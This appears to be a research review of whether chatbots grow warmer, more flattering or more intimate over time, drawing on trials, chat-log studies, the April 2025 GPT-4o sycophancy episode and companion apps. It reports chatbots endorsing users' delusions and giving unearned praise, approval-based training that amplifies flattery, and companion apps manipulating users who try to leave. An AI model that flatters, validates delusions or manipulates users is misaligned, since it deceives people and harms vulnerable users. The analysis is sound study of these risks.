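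Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial has the strength of a control group, which played word games. They point out that Croes and Antheunis's 2021 chatbot study, one of the earlier ones to follow people for weeks, had no control group. Without one, it is hard to separate people's boredom with a chatbot from their boredom with taking part in research. The word-game group helps with this, but it can't show which feature of Replika people respond to, because a commercial chatbot differs from word games in many ways.

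*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger trial, by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), emotional dependence and problematic use varied with the kind of conversation and with whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the outset, or felt more socially attracted to it, became more dependent. Dependence is closer to wanting than to liking, so these results don't show whether anyone habituated.

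*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same combination of topics and voices, and probably the same participants. It reports that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If a company measures its users' preferences after a month, those preferences may therefore be partly a result of using its product.

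Experience with one chatbot can also affect how people see another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their perceptions of the two had begun to converge. If enjoyment follows the same pattern, a new version that stands out in a week-long test, like those Meta ran on its character models, could seem much like the old one by the end of the month.

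The surveys in that study also draw on addiction researchers' idea of tolerance, in which "increasing amounts of the activity are required to achieve previous effects". Tolerance is close to escalation from the user's side, but it concerns the amount of use. Someone could develop tolerance, needing two hours of chat instead of one, while the chatbot's manner stayed the same.

Dropout is also a problem in longer studies. In a 12-month survey reported in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four rounds. The survey measured how often people used chatbots for social purposes, which can remain high after enjoyment has faded. Long-term users may also stay because the relationship suits them. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues in which people came to trust chatbots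 more and disclose more to them over time. Such accounts show that not everyone gets bored, but they can't show how a random sample would respond.

### First impressions and late ratings

Agreeable chatbots look much better in experiments with a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), people discussed real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic version made them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it, but less willing to repair the conflict. In the 2025 preprint, people rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality on average and trusted the model more. Fortune (2026) reports that people were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic version again.

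Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference when 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots for three turns each. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another set of experiments, summarised in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, validation also drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

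Developers often train models on first impressions of this kind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of people's choices between replies. In all three, people more often preferred the more agreeable reply when the user made a valid claim and didn't seem very open to other views. The margin was 21.8 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. When the claim was invalid and the user seemed open, the less agreeable reply won there by 3.5 points.

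Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of warm behaviour. Companies could reduce this error by collecting ratings after people have used a model for a while. In the trial, waiting until the twentieth conversation would have cut the measured advantage of warm models by more than half. Users would still rate warm models above cold ones, but companies would have less reason to sacrifice other qualities, such as accuracy, for warmth.

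Late ratings have the same credit-assignment problem as retention, so they would work best for choosing between whole versions of a chatbot. The British trial avoided this problem by keeping the chatbot's warmth at the same strength for each person throughout, so the last rating reflected a month of the same treatment.

Habituation lowers the warmth score when late raters judge the chatbot they have been using, but it can raise the score of a new, warmer candidate when they compare the two, as in the earlier example of yearly releases. A company that simply recruited experienced users as raters could therefore speed up the escalation it was trying to prevent. It should instead assign each candidate to a separate group from the start and compare the groups after a month.

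Relying only on the final rating could overcorrect. In the simple model, fully adapted users feel only the annoyance, so they would give the coldest chatbot the highest score, even if a warmer one had given them weeks of pleasure. An average over the month would reflect both the early enjoyment and the later fading. The company would also have to include ratings from people who left, or it would hear mainly from those who hadn't tired of the chatbot.

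The question should be about enjoyment or benefit, not just whether people want to continue, because asking only that late in a trial could reward the growing attachment that the British trial found. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses an incentivized version of the question about continuing, in which a small share of participants get a later conversation based on their choice. This makes the answer more sincere, but someone can sincerely choose a chatbot they enjoy less than they used to.

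Waiting also gives people time to find out whether the chatbot was right. A planned trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, varies whether people learn the correct answers before or after they rate an AI's responses. Later ratings may be lower because people have grown used to compliments or because they have discovered that the compliments were undeserved, and this design would help to separate the two reasons.

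Ratings given after weeks of use may discourage sycophancy less than they discourage warmth. In the American trial, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot in the third week than in the first. A company that asked them in the third week how well the chatbot understood them would have had even more reason to train its next one to agree with users.

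## Chat logs and product changes in deployed assistants

The month-long trials kept each chatbot's manner as steady as possible, which is a good way to measure how people respond but leaves little room for escalation. A commercial chatbot's manner can change during a conversation and again when the company releases a new version. Chat logs and model comparisons record both kinds of change. They are mostly evidence about the second link, that the system gives people newer or stronger material, because few of them measure how one person's response changed over time.

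### Grand claims in the delusional-spiral logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered an open survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers kept 19 usable logs that showed signs of delusion, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, one of the main models in ChatGPT at the time. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

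Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the messages against 28 descriptions, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. One description was of messages that give grand, historical or cosmic significance to the user or the conversation. For example, the chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions. Averaged across the 19 users, 37.5% of chatbot messages fitted this description.

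That figure is probably too high. The researchers checked 20 messages by hand for this description. Gemini had flagged 13 of them, but most human raters agreed on only four. If the same error rate applied to all the chatbots' messages, about 12% would qualify, though 13 flagged messages are far too few for a reliable correction. Raters confirmed the label for ordinary positive affirmation more often, in 15 of 18 flagged messages, and Gemini applied it to 65% of chatbot messages.

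The researchers tested whether messages of a given kind tend to be followed by more conversation than other messages at the same relative point, and found that messages with grand claims were. They didn't test whether grand claims become more frequent as a conversation lengthens. Grand claims may keep people talking, but they may also accumulate as a conversation goes on, so that long conversations contain more of them. Some topics, such as a supposed discovery in physics, may also lead to both grand claims and long conversations. The study can't show whether the claims grew stronger either, because the analysis recorded only whether each message contained a grand claim.

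Some individual logs look like escalation. One user began by asking for career advice and later started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. But the researchers selected logs that contained delusions, so many were bound to move from the ordinary to the strange. People whose conversations stayed ordinary had no reason to send them in.

The study also lists when each user had their longest conversation, which we would expect to come late if users had needed more and more of the chatbot to get the same effect. Of the 14 people who submitted more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. This is weak evidence against steady growth in use, since later conversations may have been shorter because users were recovering, and a short conversation can still be intense. The logs contain no regular ratings of enjoyment, so they can't show whether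 users enjoyed the chatbot less over time.

### Conversations that build on their own tone

A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones even if the user never gets bored and nobody rewards engagement. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using a closely related set of logs from 19 users. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and classified 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as doing so.

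The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model estimates how much the user and the chatbot each influence the other's later messages and their own. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit significantly worse, which counts against the idea that these chatbots merely echoed their users.

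A user's delusional message strongly influenced the chatbot at first, but that influence halved in less than one reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a much weaker initial influence on it, but this took about 2.5 of its messages to halve, so the effects of successive messages could accumulate. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while the user's raised them by about a quarter. For a typical user in this model, tripling the odds would raise the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 19%.

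These results support the idea that a chatbot builds on its own earlier text, which would produce the second link without the third. But the evidence is correlational. If a conversation is about a faster-than-light engine for 50 messages, many of them will look delusional whether or not each one influences the next. The labelling model was also given the three messages before the one it was labelling, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. And the statistical model assumes that each user's sensitivity to the chatbot stays constant, so it can't detect the gradual weakening that habituation would cause.

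Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, replaced the human user with a second model and had the pairs discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a style typical of that model, even if neither copy had been told to take a side. When different models talked, some changed more than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

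Ko and Geiping measured changes in style, which aren't necessarily increases in intensity. They also recount a clearer example of rising intensity. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. In more than 90% of conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned the other's warmth slightly more strongly. Training may have given the model this tendency, but no user's boredom or approval influenced these conversations as they happened.

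This kind of build-up seems to have limits. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's next-word predictions diverged from a reference model's over a conversation, and found that the gap didn't grow indefinitely. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models personas and tracked them over 100 turns. Cold personas grew warmer and sarcastic ones milder as each model moved back towards its default tone. A chatbot that grows warmer in a chat log may therefore be returning to its default. If so, its warmth should level off there, and a chatbot that started warmer than its default should cool down.

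Flattery can also be missed if it is strong from the start and doesn't increase. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' stated opinions over five turns. The rate of drift towards the user's side was 51% when the user asked directly for an opinion, but only 36% when the user argued a case, because the models often conceded in their first reply and had less room to move. Arguments produced more sycophancy overall, but they would have seemed less worrying to someone looking only for an increase.

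### Warmer models from 2023 to 2025

Kirk and colleagues looked for escalation between releases by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, the trait they controlled in their trial. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), which is a large increase on this scale. This is the broadest evidence for the release-to-release form of the second link.

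The survey doesn't show why the scores rose. It also treats each model as a separate release, so the average could have risen partly because warmer model families became more common, even if no single product changed as much. And separate prompts can't show whether a model becomes warmer with one person over time.

Kirk and colleagues also compared these models with the versions of the chatbot in their trial. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a steering strength of +0.28, whereas participants found a strength of about +0.5 most engaging. Companies could therefore have made their models more appealing by adding warmth even if nobody had habituated. Warmth should level off near the preferred level if that preference is fixed, but it could rise further if users keep adapting and favouring warmer versions. Scoring models released in 2026 on the same prompts, with the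 same judge, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that increased flattery. The company rolled it out to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

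The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" in which the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Willison (2025) cited an absurd business idea that the model had praised as genius.

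By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt "slightly off", but it did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release.

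The Decoder, summarising reporting by The New York Times, says that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, and that the new version won internal tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone reportedly found that version too sycophantic, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The episode is consistent with the idea that rewarding approval increases flattery. So is the case of Meta's chatbot, which became more effusive when trained on heart reactions. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. The OpenAI episode is relevant to the second link because one release was more flattering than the one before. It provides no evidence for the third link, because OpenAI's accounts don't suggest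 that users had tired of the previous version's compliments.

The backlash showed that some users rejected excessive flattery, and such rejection might limit escalation. But the people who complained weren't a random sample, and OpenAI didn't report that average ratings or use fell after the release. In its account, OpenAI emphasised safety concerns, such as mental health and emotional over-reliance. A system that responded only to thumbs-up ratings and return visits might have kept the new version.

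The size of the change probably made it easier to notice. Users could compare the model's praise with what they had got a few days earlier. Smaller steps might have provoked a weaker reaction, as gradually rising tones did in some of the lab experiments.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is consistent with a concern that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, but OpenAI gave no evidence that users had. The promise also did not specify how OpenAI would measure satisfaction.

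### Irritated users and unearned praise

Complaints about flattery continued after the rollback. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts from July to December 2025, using 73 terms related to sycophancy, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Many users found the compliments irritating, especially at the start of a reply. One described screaming inside after every response and wanting the chatbot to just answer the question.

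Some users had learned to suppress the chatbot's praise, for example by giving it a different persona. Others wanted affirmation, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental health problems. Making a chatbot more flattering for everyone could therefore drive some users away while appealing more to others.

The complaints could reflect habituation, with users tiring of compliments they first enjoyed, or they could come from people who disliked the compliments from the start. Noshin and colleagues didn't follow people over time, so their study can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show how common the irritation is. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, but they had found the posts by searching for words associated with it.

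In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give more praise than a user has earned. They scored the praise in each reply and compared it with how much was warranted, given the quality of the user's contribution and what could be expected of someone like that user. Getting a simple sum right warrants warm praise for a five-year-old but very little for an engineer. The excess is the praise given minus the praise warranted, or zero if that is negative.

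The researchers built 13,200 test cases from different kinds of users and contributions. In half of them, the user also asked "What do you think?" The table shows how often each model's praise was excessive:

| Model | All cases | User doesn't ask | User asks "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
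| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The overall figure for GPT-5.4 looks too high, because two equal halves with rates of 7.1% and 15.2% should average about 11%. The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also uncertain. People who judged a sample of replies found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's and 18.6% of Claude's.

Claude praised users excessively in 0.3% of chemistry cases but 41.9% of moral-reasoning cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of moral-reasoning cases and DeepSeek in 67.7%. All four models often described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful or sophisticated. Moral questions rarely have an answer that users can check, so undeserved praise may be harder to notice.

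These 2026 measurements show how much excessive praise the models give, but they don't extend Kirk and colleagues' trend, because praise is only one part of relationship-seeking and Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test earlier versions of the same models. They also studied mostly short conversations, so their results can't show whether praise increases as a relationship continues.

One of its findings does suggest why users might stop responding to praise. The amount of praise warranted rose almost 200-fold from the least deserving cases to the most deserving, but the amount GPT-5.4 gave only roughly quadrupled. Users would therefore hear fairly similar praise for very different work. They could habituate to this repetition, but they might also learn to ignore praise that depends so little on what they wrote. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't measure users' reactions, so their study can't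 show whether either happens.

### Intimacy that increases with use

A companion app can also escalate according to a fixed rule, without learning from anyone's reactions. For example, an app could give users points for chatting every day, then have its character flirt at 100 points and talk about sex at 300. Press coverage of Ani, an animated companion that xAI launched in its Grok app in July 2025, described a similar system. A user's affection level rose as they chatted, and higher levels unlocked more sexual behaviour.

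A rule like this guarantees the within-user form of the second link, because the same person gets more intimate material as they keep using the app. It needn't involve the third link, because points go up whether the user is bored or delighted, and a fading response doesn't trigger the change. Designers might still have chosen the rule because they expected users to get bored, or they might have copied it from video games, where the promise of the next level gives people a reason to return. That promise would encourage wanting even if people enjoyed the new level no more than the last.

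Usage records from an app that unlocks more intimate material as people chat more could easily mislead researchers. The people who chat most have the most time to habituate and also unlock the most intimate material, so a fading response and rising intensity would appear together even if neither had caused the other.

De Freitas and colleagues, cited in the delusional-spiral paper, found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to end a conversation. This resembles the optimizer in the simple model that raises intensity to keep the user from leaving. But people say goodbye for many reasons besides boredom, so this finding isn't evidence of habituation.

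A company could test whether greater intimacy offsets habituation by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for warmth, keeping a random group of users at one level while others advance as usual. To test the third link, outside researchers would need to know whether the company unlocks new levels sooner for people whose enjoyment has dropped.
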